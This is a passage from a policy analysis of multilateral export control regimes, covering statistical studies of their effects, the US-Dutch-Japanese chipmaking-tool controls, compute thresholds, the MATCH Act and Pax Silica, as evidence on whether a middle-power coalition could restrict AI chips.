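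Without that combination of alarm and pressure, middle powers have moved more slowly. Wassenaar members were already discussing quantum technology and additive manufacturing in 2022, but EU-wide controls took effect only in November 2025. Getting around the Russian veto took about as long as CSIS says it can take to add a new entry by consensus. Some national governments were quicker, with controls in force by 2023 or 2024. A new generation of AI chips can arrive in less than three years, so a coalition would probably have to let members act nationally first and align their lists afterwards. Buyers could exploit the gaps in the meantime.

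## Statistical studies and surveys of officials

The case histories cover a few countries, most of which had several reasons for giving up or keeping their weapons. Statistical studies compare many countries over many years, so the peculiarities of any one country matter less. Researchers have attempted few such studies of supplier regimes because governments publish little about what they refuse to sell.

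### Trade between members

Fan, Handley and Limão (2026), in *Multilateral Export Control Regimes and Aggregate Exports*, applied a gravity model to trade from 1965 to 2010 and found that countries that control exports together trade more with one another. A gravity model predicts how much two countries trade from the size of their economies and the cost of trading between them, which depends on such things as distance and tariffs. Economists then check whether pairs that share another feature, here membership of the same regime, trade more or less than the model predicts.

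Fan and colleagues report that pairs of countries in the same regime traded considerably more with each other. The difference varied between regimes, but was about as large as the effect of a preferential trade agreement, under which countries lower their tariffs for each other. They see the regimes as a form of regulatory coordination. An official may approve a sale more readily if the buyer's government has similar controls, as the Australia Group implied in 2002 when it argued that licensing helps legitimate trade. If membership does increase trade, an AI coalition could offer a reluctant supplier that benefit as well as, or instead of, money.

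The size of the effect is a reason for doubt, however. Michael Beck, a specialist at the University of Georgia, points out that controls apply to only a small percentage of exports (Beck (2000), in *Reforming the Multilateral Export Control Regimes*). If controlled goods made up $5 of every $100 that two countries trade, trade in those goods would have to grow sevenfold, to $35, for membership to raise total trade by 30% through them alone. Membership could also help indirectly, since a factory may need a controlled component to make an uncontrolled product, but something else probably explains part of the difference.

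Controls can also discourage trade between members. In 1999, DaimlerChrysler Aerospace told its engineers to avoid American parts "at all costs", although the United States and Germany both belonged to all four regimes. According to Beck, the German company was tired of delays and uncertainty over American licences.

The finding also does not refute the complaint that the regimes are cartels, because the gap between members and outsiders would widen whether members traded more with one another or outsiders found it harder to buy from them.

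### Which countries join

Countries that trust each other tend to trade more and are also more likely to join the same regime, so it is hard to tell how membership itself affects trade. In the following invented example, membership has no effect.

| Relationship | Pairs in the same regime | Other pairs | Trade per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close partners | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Distant partners | 10 | 50 | 20 |

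The 40 pairs in the same regime trade 80 each on average, and the other 60 trade about 33. A researcher who compared these averages would conclude that membership more than doubles trade. The difference disappears if the researcher compares close partners only with other close partners, but trade statistics don't record how much partners trust each other.

Economists often deal with this problem by comparing each pair of countries with itself over time. *Monetary Regimes and Trade before the Classical Gold Standard* (2025) uses this method to study a nineteenth-century currency union. It gives each pair its own baseline, known as a country-pair fixed effect, so that permanent features of the relationship, such as distance, do not affect the comparison.

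The method fails when two countries become closer at about the time they join a regime. Suppose five of the distant pairs in the example become close partners and join a regime in the same year. Their trade rises from 20 to 100, and the researcher attributes the whole increase to the regime.

In Europe, too, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia all joined both the Australia Group and NATO in 2004, according to an appendix to Fan and colleagues' study. They also joined the EU that year. It would be very difficult to work out how much of their later trade was due to the Australia Group.

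Of the 17 countries in the Australia Group at the end of 1985, 13 belonged to NATO, and alliances may protect trade from political disputes. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025) estimates how trade responds when relations between two governments change, and finds no statistically clear response among pairs of NATO members or pairs of EU members. Such countries might have kept trading through a dispute even if they had not shared a list of controlled chemicals.

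A before-and-after comparison would have to rely on the two members that joined CoCom late, Spain in 1985 and Australia in 1989, and on CoCom's closure in 1994. The other 15 members had joined by 1953, long before the trade data begin.

There is also direct evidence that some governments joined to increase their trade. After Brazil entered the missile regime, a foreign ministry spokesperson said "we have obtained a passport" to other countries' technology. Beck adds that Russia and Ukraine wanted access to the space launch market, and that Hungary and Poland developed nuclear export controls partly to gain access to Western markets. These countries may well have got what they wanted. But if a government expects its trade to grow and joins a regime to support that growth, its experience is weak evidence of what membership would do for a government without such prospects.

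Membership is also an imperfect measure of control. *Do Export Control Regimes Have Members They Really Need?*, a 2004 article, argues that many members have no nuclear, missile, chemical or biological programmes, let alone anything to export. When such a country joins, the supply of dangerous goods does not change.

### Missiles that countries never acquired

The most direct statistical test of whether denial works is to count weapons. *The State Of The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Knox, 2017), written for an undergraduate research programme at the University of Pennsylvania, compiles a list of the ballistic missiles that every country held in May 2017 and examines how they had spread over time. Knox concluded that the regime had slowed their spread and kept new missile powers to fairly basic types.

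This agrees with the favourable case histories by Karp and Spector. Knox also found weaknesses that appear in those histories: Middle Eastern countries remained outside the regime, imported missiles helped buyers start their own industries, and some members undermined the rules. Some demand may also have moved to cruise missiles. Alberque and Wright say more countries wanted these as they became faster, more accurate and better able to survive attack.

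Neither Knox's list nor Karp's count of countries considering intercontinental missiles can show why missiles spread slowly. The Cold War ended soon after the regime began in 1987, so comparing the years before and after that date can't separate the effects of the two events. Researchers also can't observe how missiles would have spread without the regime.

Such a list cannot show whether export controls stopped a country from building a weapon. If 100 countries have no ballistic missiles, the figure is the same whether controls stopped twenty of them or none. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know which governments had tried to buy the parts and been refused. The members' secret denial notifications contain much of this information. Releasing those that are several decades old would make a much better study possible and might reveal little of use to today's buyers.

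On the test of denial, Knox's figures are consistent with a real delay, but they don't show how long it was or how much of it the regime caused.

### Illegal shipments

In *Investigating 21st Century Proliferation Pathways*, Starks (2024) studied illegal exports. He coded 816 documents, covering 2007 to 2022, that the US Commerce Department published on companies and people it had caught. He recorded each combination of product and route separately, which gave him 1,397 observations. For example, he counted three routes for an American company that sent electronics to Russia through Estonia, through Estonia and then Finland, and through Finland alone.

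About 70% of these shipments went directly from the United States to their final destination. Of the 420 that passed through another country first, over a quarter went through the United Arab Emirates, which belongs to none of the four regimes. The most common destination was Iran.

Starks then used an exponential random graph model to study dual-use goods alone. Such a model compares a real network with many simulated ones to estimate which characteristics make a link between two countries more likely. It suits smuggling because the links depend on one another. For example, a buyer under sanctions looks for a middleman who can still order American goods.

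Starks expected countries in more regimes to appear less often in the network, because they should have stronger controls. The results did not support this, and there was mixed evidence that such countries were more likely to receive illegal shipments. Starks was also surprised that countries with more globalised economies were less likely to be involved, and suggests that they may have better customs services. That explanation fits the Belgian isopropanol case, where the main failure was at customs.

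Regime members may have more recorded smuggling cases because investigators discover a larger share of the illegal shipments to them, so a higher count doesn't show that joining a regime attracts smugglers. Suppose 100 illegal shipments go to a member and 200 to an outsider. If the member's government helps American investigators, they might discover 30% of the shipments to the member and only 10% of those to the outsider. The published record would then contain 30 cases for the member and 20 for the outsider, although the outsider received twice as many shipments. Starks calls this a "hidden population" problem, because nobody knows how many illegal exports there are in total.

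Starks's data also cover only exports from the United States, because no other government publishes as many detailed cases. Many documents give no clear dates, so he used 2008 figures to describe each country throughout. India, one of the ten most common destinations, therefore counts as an outsider to the missile regime and the Australia Group even for the years after it joined them. He had to leave out Hong Kong and North Korea, among others, for lack of data.

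Only 72 of the 1,397 observations involved software or technical knowledge. Starks thinks this is because officials find electronic transfers much harder to detect than parcels. A coalition that tried to control model weights would face the same difficulty, and it could learn very little from a low number of known violations.

### Common lists and national decisions

Many governments have adopted the regimes' lists, but their officials may still decide differently about the same item. In *Beyond Economics and Security*, a University of Washington dissertation, Pryor (2016) compared American, British and Japanese exports of controlled technology to China from the late 1990s onwards. Pryor chose three advanced, allied countries that had agreed to the same lists, so that poor administration would be unlikely to explain any differences.

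Differences still appeared, which governments usually attribute to the conflict between selling goods and protecting national security. Pryor argues that they also depend on how much say the defence ministry has in licensing and what kind of danger officials associate with a technology. A government worried about human rights may be strict about surveillance equipment but relaxed about a machine tool. Several people Pryor interviewed in Japan said that their country was stricter than European governments and, in some cases, than the United States.

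The evidence covers only three countries and one buyer, so the explanations remain tentative. China may also have ordered different things from each country. Customs codes were designed for collecting tariffs and correspond only loosely to control lists. A plain stainless steel valve and one with a corrosion-resistant lining look the same from outside, but as Starks notes, only the second is likely to need a licence. Counting all valves may therefore misclassify ordinary trade as sensitive.

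*CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, avoids the problem by using records of individual exports that include the official control classification. The share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. Fan and colleagues' trade data end in 2010, before this increase.

Pryor also describes a case in which middle powers set the standard. In 2013 Britain and France proposed that Wassenaar control certain surveillance systems, because governments had used Western products to help suppress the Arab Spring protests. All 41 members agreed, including the United States, and the EU applied the new controls the following year. In 2015 the US Commerce Department asked for public comments on its own version of the controls. Google, Microsoft and other companies objected that it would hinder security research, and members of Congress joined them. By March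 2016 the US government had said it would propose removing the controls.

Like the case histories, this evidence shows that governments will adopt a common list fairly readily and that a middle power can write an entry on it. How each government applies the list depends on its own companies, ministries and customs officers. An AI coalition that agreed on a definition of a dangerous chip or model would still need to compare its members' actual licensing decisions periodically.

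### Following Washington's lead

The clearest statistical evidence concerns the influence of the United States on other countries. Peterson (2021), in *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences*, asked whether other countries sell fewer dual-use goods to a state after the United States imposes sanctions on it. He used data on trade between pairs of countries since the end of the Cold War and matched dual-use goods to customs codes. He counted only sanctions that both marked the target as a violator of international norms, for example over nuclear weapons or terrorism, and made clear that selling dual-use goods to the target would undermine American policy.

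Peterson found that these sanctions were associated with lower dual-use exports from third countries. He suggests two reasons, neither of which requires Washington to threaten anyone openly. Governments may enforce their controls more strictly to avoid offending the United States, and companies may decide on their own that a sale has become too risky.

Selection is a problem here too, because the United States tends to sanction governments that many of its allies also distrust, and some of those allies might have cut their sales anyway. Sanctions can also damage the target's economy, leaving it with less money for imports. Official trade figures omit goods smuggled through a third country under a false description.

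Later studies of semiconductors suggest that export controls do reduce exports from the country that imposes them. *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations* (Hayakawa, 2024) applied gravity models to monthly trade from January 2018 to September 2023 and found that American rules reduced American exports to China, particularly of processors. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research service, also found that American chip exports fell, but that exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose after the United States acted alone.

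The two results can both be right. Peterson's is an average over many sanctioned countries, most of which are much smaller customers than China. Suppliers gain far more by ignoring restrictions when the buyer is building a whole chip industry. Peterson also studied sanctions imposed on countries accused of breaking widely shared norms, whereas many governments saw the chip rules as part of a contest between two superpowers. Even so, the European finding suggests that if a coalition leaves out a major supplier, that supplier may replace the coalition's members in the market, just as Japanese and European companies replaced American ones that withdrew.

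Researchers have not been able to run similar tests of the opposite relationship, in which smaller states restrain a superpower. There are only two superpowers, and neither has often faced a coalition of suppliers that excluded the other. Statistical tests require many comparable events, so case histories will probably remain the better evidence. The case histories in the previous two sections include few examples of smaller states restraining a superpower.

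All research on controls and trade faces a further difficulty because governments choose what to restrict. *Geopolitical Distance and Targeted Trade* finds that export controls fall disproportionately on high-technology products and on economically important trading relationships. Trade in advanced chips was likely to change quickly even without controls, so a researcher cannot simply compare it with trade in furniture and attribute the difference to a licence requirement.

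### What the officials thought

Much of the record is secret, so another approach is to ask the people who have seen it. In 2001 and 2002 four researchers at the University of Georgia interviewed officials from 24 countries, including the United States, Russia, Japan and Australia, and sent a short questionnaire to current and former export control officials. Beck, Craft and colleagues (2002) report in *Strengthening Multilateral Export Controls* that a majority of respondents thought the regimes were doing an "average" job. Eighty per cent thought multilateral controls had become more effective over the previous ten years.

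Few people answered the questionnaire, despite promises of anonymity and repeated reminders, so Beck and colleagues used it mainly to support what they had heard in interviews. The respondents were also judging their own work. Those who believed in the regimes may have been more willing to reply, which would make the result too favourable, although the same may have been true of officials with complaints. The answers are more than twenty years old and predate Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

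The interviews are more informative than the percentages. No official wanted to abolish the regimes, but many complained that one or two members could block everything, and they usually cited Russia. Some nevertheless thought Russia would have exported more dangerous goods if it had not been a member. If they were right, a coalition that excludes a difficult supplier makes decisions faster but may do less to restrain what that supplier sells.

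Officials from smaller countries said that large members often warned them about a buyer without sharing the intelligence behind the warning. Unable to check the warnings, some suspected that the large countries wanted to hold back their competitors. Such suspicion could be worse in an AI coalition, where a warning about a customer might come from the government of a country with a rival chipmaker.

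The same centre surveyed 120 leading American exporters of military and dual-use goods in 2001. Nearly 54% of the companies had reported their own violations to the government, and 30% of respondents believed violations were frequent in their industry. More than 81% named ignorance of the rules as an important cause. The case histories understate this cause because they are mostly about deliberate deception. A coalition could prevent some illegal exports just by explaining its rules well.

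Beck and colleagues wanted governments to merge the four regimes into one organisation that could make decisions without unanimity, but the members never did. Governments founding an AI coalition could choose majority voting from the start, when no member would have to give up an existing veto.

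## Chips and chipmaking tools in supply figures, negotiations and trade results

An AI coalition would need goods that its members could refuse to sell, whatever its voting rules. Most of the companies involved in producing advanced AI chips are in six economies. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each hold at least one important step in production, and the United States contributes designs, software or parts to nearly every step.

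### Who holds each step

American companies such as Nvidia design the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Chatham House describes TSMC as the world's largest foundry, meaning a company that makes chips for other companies. TSMC coats a silicon wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and uses a lithography machine to project a circuit pattern onto it. It then washes and etches the wafer, and repeats the process for each layer. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, in which South Korean companies lead.

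Printing smaller features on a chip requires light with a shorter wavelength. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres and can make chips down to what the industry calls the 7-nanometre generation. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and make the generations after that. One EUV machine costs between $150 million and $400 million, according to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* reports that ASML makes about 70 a year and that its only competitor in DUV immersion is Japan's Nikon.

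| Step | Main suppliers outside the United States | American part | Who would have to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker | Light source built in San Diego, inspection tools, licensed patents | The Netherlands |
| EUV mirrors and lasers | Zeiss and Trumpf (Germany) | Trumpf's laser goes into the American light source | Germany |
| DUV immersion lithography | ASML and Nikon (Japan) | Chips and design software | The Netherlands and Japan |
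| Photoresist | JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (Japan) | Little in the chemical itself | Japan, for most of the supply |
| High-bandwidth memory | Samsung and SK Hynix (South Korea) | Manufacturing tools, and a rival supplier, Micron | South Korea, though Micron would remain |
| Fabrication of AI chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | Chip designs, design software, manufacturing tools | Taiwan, though weaker alternatives would remain |
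| Chip design and design software | Few | Most of it | Middle powers could withhold little |

Each of these governments could legally refuse exports without Washington's permission. The foreign direct product rule lets the United States block a foreign company's sales but not compel them. Washington could, however, respond by withholding American parts. ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds the EUV light source in California. If the Dutch government stopped deliveries to American customers, the United States could stop exports of light sources, leaving ASML unable to build EUV machines for any customer.

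This dependence goes back to the 1990s. After Congress cut funding for the US Energy Department's EUV research in 1996, Intel formed a consortium to continue it. In 1999 the consortium merged with a group that ASML and Zeiss had started. Trade tensions kept Nikon and Canon out. In 2001 ASML bought the leading American lithography company and became the only lithography firm with access to the American patents. Its monopoly is therefore partly a result of American decisions about which foreign companies to admit.

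Germany could in theory stop EUV production too, because only Zeiss makes the mirrors. But most dual-use goods move freely within the EU, so the German government would find it hard to keep the mirrors from a Dutch factory. Japanese photoresist may be easier to withhold. ORF Middle East says the three Japanese companies dominate the supply. Chip factories use up photoresist, so a refusal would take effect when stocks ran out, whereas a lithography machine already delivered keeps working at least as long as someone maintains it.

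A refusal to export aimed at American AI developers would hurt other middle powers first. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so the Netherlands would have to withhold chipmaking machines from TSMC to slow American AI. Taiwan could refuse to make the chips, but it relies on American support against China.

A supplier loses less by turning away a single buyer when demand is strong. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reports that ASML's third-quarter sales were €11.7 billion. *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Caixin (财新网), reports that by October ASML was already discussing orders for 2030. A company with a queue can sell the refused machine to the next customer, so in the repeated game the temptation p would shrink from the whole price to whatever extra the refused buyer would have paid. That helps little if the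 refused buyers make up most of the queue.

### How the Netherlands came to restrict its machines

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The China specialist Sanne van der Lugt told Innovation Origins that the understanding with Washington allowed sales of older DUV machines because those machines could not make the most advanced chips.

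Chinese engineers then made advanced chips on DUV machines by exposing each wafer several times. In October 2022 the United States put controls on 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and asked its allies to do the same. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge, called the American controls a "down payment". The following month the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the United States could not simply impose changes, "because the Americans need us too".

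President Biden raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte at the White House in January 2023, and the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached a deal later that month. They did not publish the terms. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* pointed out that some Dutch changes might never become public, such as a switch from judging licence applications case by case to refusing them by default.

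In June 2023 the Netherlands imposed a licence requirement on DUV immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less. Overlay measures how precisely a machine aligns one pattern on top of another, and lower is better. It is a sensible parameter to control because repeated exposure fails if the patterns do not line up. In September, however, the government gave ASML licences to keep shipping until January 2024. Reports suggest that 21 DUV machines went to China in October and 16 in November.

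That October the United States extended its own rules to Dutch machines with an overlay between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres that were bound for plants making advanced chips. American rules usually apply to a foreign product only when controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, known as the de minimis level. The United States set that level at zero for these machines, so any controlled American content brought them under its rules.

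In November, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo complained to ASML's chief executive about the shipments. The Dutch government revoked licences for two models in January 2024. In September 2024 it adopted controls for the 1.5 to 2.4 nanometre range, which ended the American claim to jurisdiction over those machines. In December the United States used the foreign direct product rule to control re-exports of ASML machines from third countries.

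### What the officials said about Dutch leverage

Dylan, a Harvard scholar who had led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials about these talks. ASML is about as strong a chokepoint as any middle power could have. If it gave the Netherlands no leverage, countries with weaker positions shouldn't expect any either.

There is some evidence that it helped. Former US officials described the October 2022 controls as a bet on winning Dutch agreement quickly. The controls hurt American companies, Lam Research most of all, and addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping China manage without EUV. The Netherlands also gained months in which ASML could keep selling.

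Dylan thinks this mostly only looks like leverage. Washington would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected the controls to hold back Chinese chipmaking. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the licences for extra shipments ended soon after American officials learned of them.

The former US officials gave other reasons for not using the foreign direct product rule sooner. Some worried that allies would design American components out of their products, but the main reason was that the Biden administration wanted to treat allies as partners. None cited the risk of Dutch retaliation. One described the rule as a "pistol on the table", and many later thought they should have moved faster. On this account, the Netherlands got extra time mainly because it was an ally, not because it had ASML.

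Dylan concludes that a middle power needs to meet three conditions to have real leverage:

1. It controls something that a leading power cannot easily replace.
2. Losing that thing would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand retaliation, in the same supply chain or elsewhere, for as long as it needs to.

ASML meets the first condition. It fails the second because stopping EUV deliveries would hurt the United States but could ruin ASML. The Netherlands fails the third because it depends on the United States for much else, including its security, so the United States could retaliate in another field, as Strange's idea of structural power predicts.

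The evidence behind these conditions is thin. Dylan's post is a preview of a longer paper and does not say how many officials took part. The American officials were describing their own administration and may prefer to remember acting out of loyalty to allies. Dylan also counted the reasons that came up in the transcripts, so an official who thought Dutch retaliation too unlikely to mention would not appear in the count, although one interviewee did call the idea "sort of hard to imagine".

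The case also differs from the one a coalition would face because the Dutch never threatened to withhold machines from the United States. The two governments were arguing about how much to withhold from China, so the study shows that an unspoken threat failed to restrain Washington. An explicit threat might have worked better or provoked something worse. Because ASML depends so heavily on American parts, the Dutch failure is also weaker evidence of how much leverage Japanese chemicals would provide.

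Most importantly, the study concerns one government. The second and third conditions depend on how much harm each side can inflict and withstand, and both change if several suppliers act together. Together, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could inflict more harm than any one of them could alone, and they could share the losses from retaliation if they compensated one another.

A Leiden University thesis by van Veen, also based on interviews with officials, proposes that a critical company such as ASML mostly increases a small state's own power but reduces the power it draws from acting with others. If so, the country with the most to offer a coalition may also find it hardest to work through one.

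### Japan's controls

Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment from July 2023, under rules that did not name China. As in the Dutch case, the United States had to persuade Japan to impose the controls. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) reports that some Japanese policymakers and business leaders feared provoking Beijing and harming companies that relied on Chinese customers.

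The Netherlands and Japan held separate talks with Washington, but each needed the other's cooperation. China could have turned to Nikon if only the Netherlands had restricted immersion lithography, and could have kept buying from ASML if only Japan had. Together the two countries hold the entire supply outside China, so two middle powers could in principle withhold these machines without the agreement of any American lithography company. For etching and deposition tools they would need the United States, because American companies are major suppliers.

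Nobody knows what the Netherlands and Japan would have done on their own. One former US official told Dylan that the Netherlands acted "because the United States was forcing them to". European governments showed more initiative when they later adopted controls outside Wassenaar, but the United States favoured those controls too.

Park argues that Washington should acknowledge and offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies. A coalition without the United States would also impose uneven costs on its members, and it would have less money to offset them.

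### Stockpiles, Chinese chips and retaliation

The long negotiation gave Chinese companies time to buy chipmaking machines. China accounted for 26% of ASML's DUV immersion sales in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. Because these are shares, weaker demand elsewhere could explain part of the rise, but other figures also suggest a rush to buy. China's share of all ASML sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. According to IO+, Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are now thought to be running in Chinese factories.

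Dutch controls covered the most precise models during most of this period, but buyers could still order slightly less precise ones. By the time the limit moved from 1.5 to 2.4 nanometres, many of the newly controlled machines were already in China. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 comparison with CoCom, warns that export control regimes tend to grow in this way, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect.

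Huawei uses these machines to make its Ascend AI chips. Repeated exposure costs more and yields fewer working chips, so in the terms of the denial test, China gets a worse and more expensive product. But it still gets a product, and Ascend chips are central to Chinese AI.

The EUV ban has worked much better. Seven years after the Netherlands blocked the first sale, ASML says it has never shipped an EUV machine to China. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company's executives in 2026 that Washington believed one might have reached China. ASML rejected this and said it could account for every installed machine through remote telemetry, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*. Few goods on a chemical control list can be tracked this way, but a coalition that controlled such machines could check where they were long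 after licensing them.

China has meanwhile tried to build its own EUV machines. ORF Middle East cites a December 2025 Reuters report of a Chinese prototype that was not yet commercially viable, and takes it as a sign that pressure may speed up domestic innovation. The prototype is also consistent with a long delay, since China had already gone six years without foreign EUV machines and still could not make chips in volume with its own.

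ASML, which opposes stricter controls, and the Americans who want them both claim that the other side's policy will create a Chinese competitor. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on China, argues that Beijing will use the DUV machines to build an industry that eventually pushes ASML out. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that limiting sales would make Chinese rivals develop their tools faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

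In the same month, according to Caixin, ASML's chief executive said that Chinese lithography companies had made no significant progress and lacked motivation. That fits Dassen's argument if the companies lack motivation because their customers can still buy from ASML. But neither executive is neutral, because ASML would lose money from tighter controls.

Smugglers have reduced the effect of the controls on finished chips. Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance* describes a fast-growing black market that has led to prison sentences for people at American companies. The United States has also weakened its own restrictions by letting Nvidia keep selling advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, according to IO+. Dutch critics ask why ASML should give up Chinese sales while American companies get exemptions. Any coalition would face the same complaint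 if its leader sold what the other members withheld.

China's retaliation has become more systematic. Under decrees that Beijing issued this year, a foreign company that drops a contract because of another country's sanctions risks severe punishment. A company such as ASML could then be punished in China for obeying American law or in the United States for breaking it. IO+ also expects China to further limit exports of critical raw materials if American controls tighten.

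ASML now depends less on China for revenue, which makes such threats somewhat less dangerous. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 and about 20% in 2026, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (*美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML*, 2026).

### Why a compute threshold ages

A coalition could limit training instead of machines. Under a compute threshold, a developer that uses more than a certain number of arithmetic operations to train a model needs permission or has to submit to testing. Regulators like this measure because they can calculate it before training begins. Its weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations.

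Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If a given capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, after t years it will take

10²⁶ / 6ᵗ

| Years after governments set the threshold | Operations needed for the same capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ |

At this rate, the computing power needed to reach a given capability halves about every five months. If a coalition took three years to agree on a threshold of 10²⁶, as Wassenaar can, developers could by then reach the capability that originally required that much computing power with less than a two-hundredth of it.

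Anthropic has published evidence that this has already happened to the figure of 10²⁶. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the company's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A coalition that tested only models above that number would have missed them. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders could not have relied on those estimates to decide which models to test.

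Governments could lower the threshold each year, but it would then cover more and more developers, many of them harmless. They could also keep a compute threshold as a first filter and add a test of what the model can do. They would then have to agree on a measure of capability, which the existing regimes have not managed for AI.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long a chip embargo would delay a target in reaching a given capability. If the target can obtain only a fraction f of the computing power it would otherwise have, better algorithms make up for the missing chips after ln(1/f)/ln 6 years. The hypothetical coalition's initial 81% cut in supply would cause a delay of about eleven months. Once outside suppliers had reduced the cut to 36%, the delay would be about three months.

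These figures hold only if the target's algorithms improve as fast with fewer chips. Progress may slow, because researchers need computing power for experiments, so the real delay could be longer. Kaplan, who thinks algorithmic progress has contributed most to recent gains, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The target would also remain behind any rival that had both the better algorithms and the chips, and that gap might matter more than the delay to a superpower in a race.

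### The MATCH Act

Members of both American parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act on 2 April 2026 to close the remaining gaps in controls on chipmaking tools. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the Act, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain".

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would require US agencies to list, within 60 days, the equipment and Chinese factories they wanted to restrict, while diplomats asked allied suppliers to adopt matching controls. After 150 days, the agencies would have to certify that every supplier country had done so or name those that had not. They would then apply American controls to equipment from the named countries. They could extend the deadline once, by at most 90 days.

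The bill covers all DUV immersion machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", which would remove the limit that moved from 1.5 to 2.4 nanometres. It also requires officials to refuse licences for servicing equipment at restricted factories, and defines servicing to include remote repairs, software updates, training and advice. This would affect machines that China had already stockpiled. The bill exempts existing plants in China that foreign companies own and run, a concession that matters to South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers.

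The United States could lift its controls for an ally that adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules. The law would expire after five years.

The bill would take away much of the discretion that protected the Netherlands in 2022 and 2023. The officials Dylan interviewed could have applied American law sooner and chose to wait. After the first American controls, the Dutch government took 23 months to match the last of those on DUV machines. The bill would give it five months, or eight with the extension.

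On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8, according to the tracking site wtfvote.us (*MATCH Act*, 2026). In late November members of Congress were still discussing whether to attach it to the annual defence bill.

The Netherlands has relied on persuasion. Its foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners", and it sent a trade delegation to Washington. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that the government was focused on preventing the MATCH bill from passing, according to The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026). IO+ estimates ASML's servicing revenue in China at $1 billion to $1.5 billion and its total Chinese sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

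The Dutch government has not publicly threatened to withhold anything from the United States in return. Some Dutch politicians want protection at the European level. The EU has an Anti-Coercion Instrument for responding jointly to economic pressure, but Innovation Origins reported disagreement about whether it would apply to ASML.

If Congress drops the bill, the Dutch campaign may deserve some credit, but so may critics who warn that the bill could backfire because Chinese chipmakers that can't get their machines serviced might take them apart and copy them.

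### Pax Silica

While Congress considered compelling US allies, the State Department was already recruiting them through Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to make supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals less dependent on China. Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain signed first, along with the United States. Greece, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India, Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway followed. Brookings reports that the EU joined in late June 2026, after initial opposition from France.

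The Netherlands attended the launch without signing and joined later. At that time, Taiwan and Canada had been invited but had not signed. While in Washington for the signing, the Dutch trade minister objected to restrictions on servicing machines in China, so joining did not end the dispute over the MATCH Act.

Like a supplier regime, Pax Silica is informal and non-binding, and it encourages members to coordinate export controls. But the United States runs it, and it offers members access to joint investments, which none of the four regimes does. This combination makes it the main competitor to any independent coalition of middle powers, because both would want the same suppliers.

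China launched a competing group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2026 with 29 founding members. The State Department drafted its letter because Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, arguing that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Pax Silica*). Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals used in advanced chips, so the United States would lose a supplier if Kazakhstan were expelled.

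The letter calls for more loyalty than the agreement requires. A signatory could ignore the letter without breaking a binding obligation, but it might lose access to investments.

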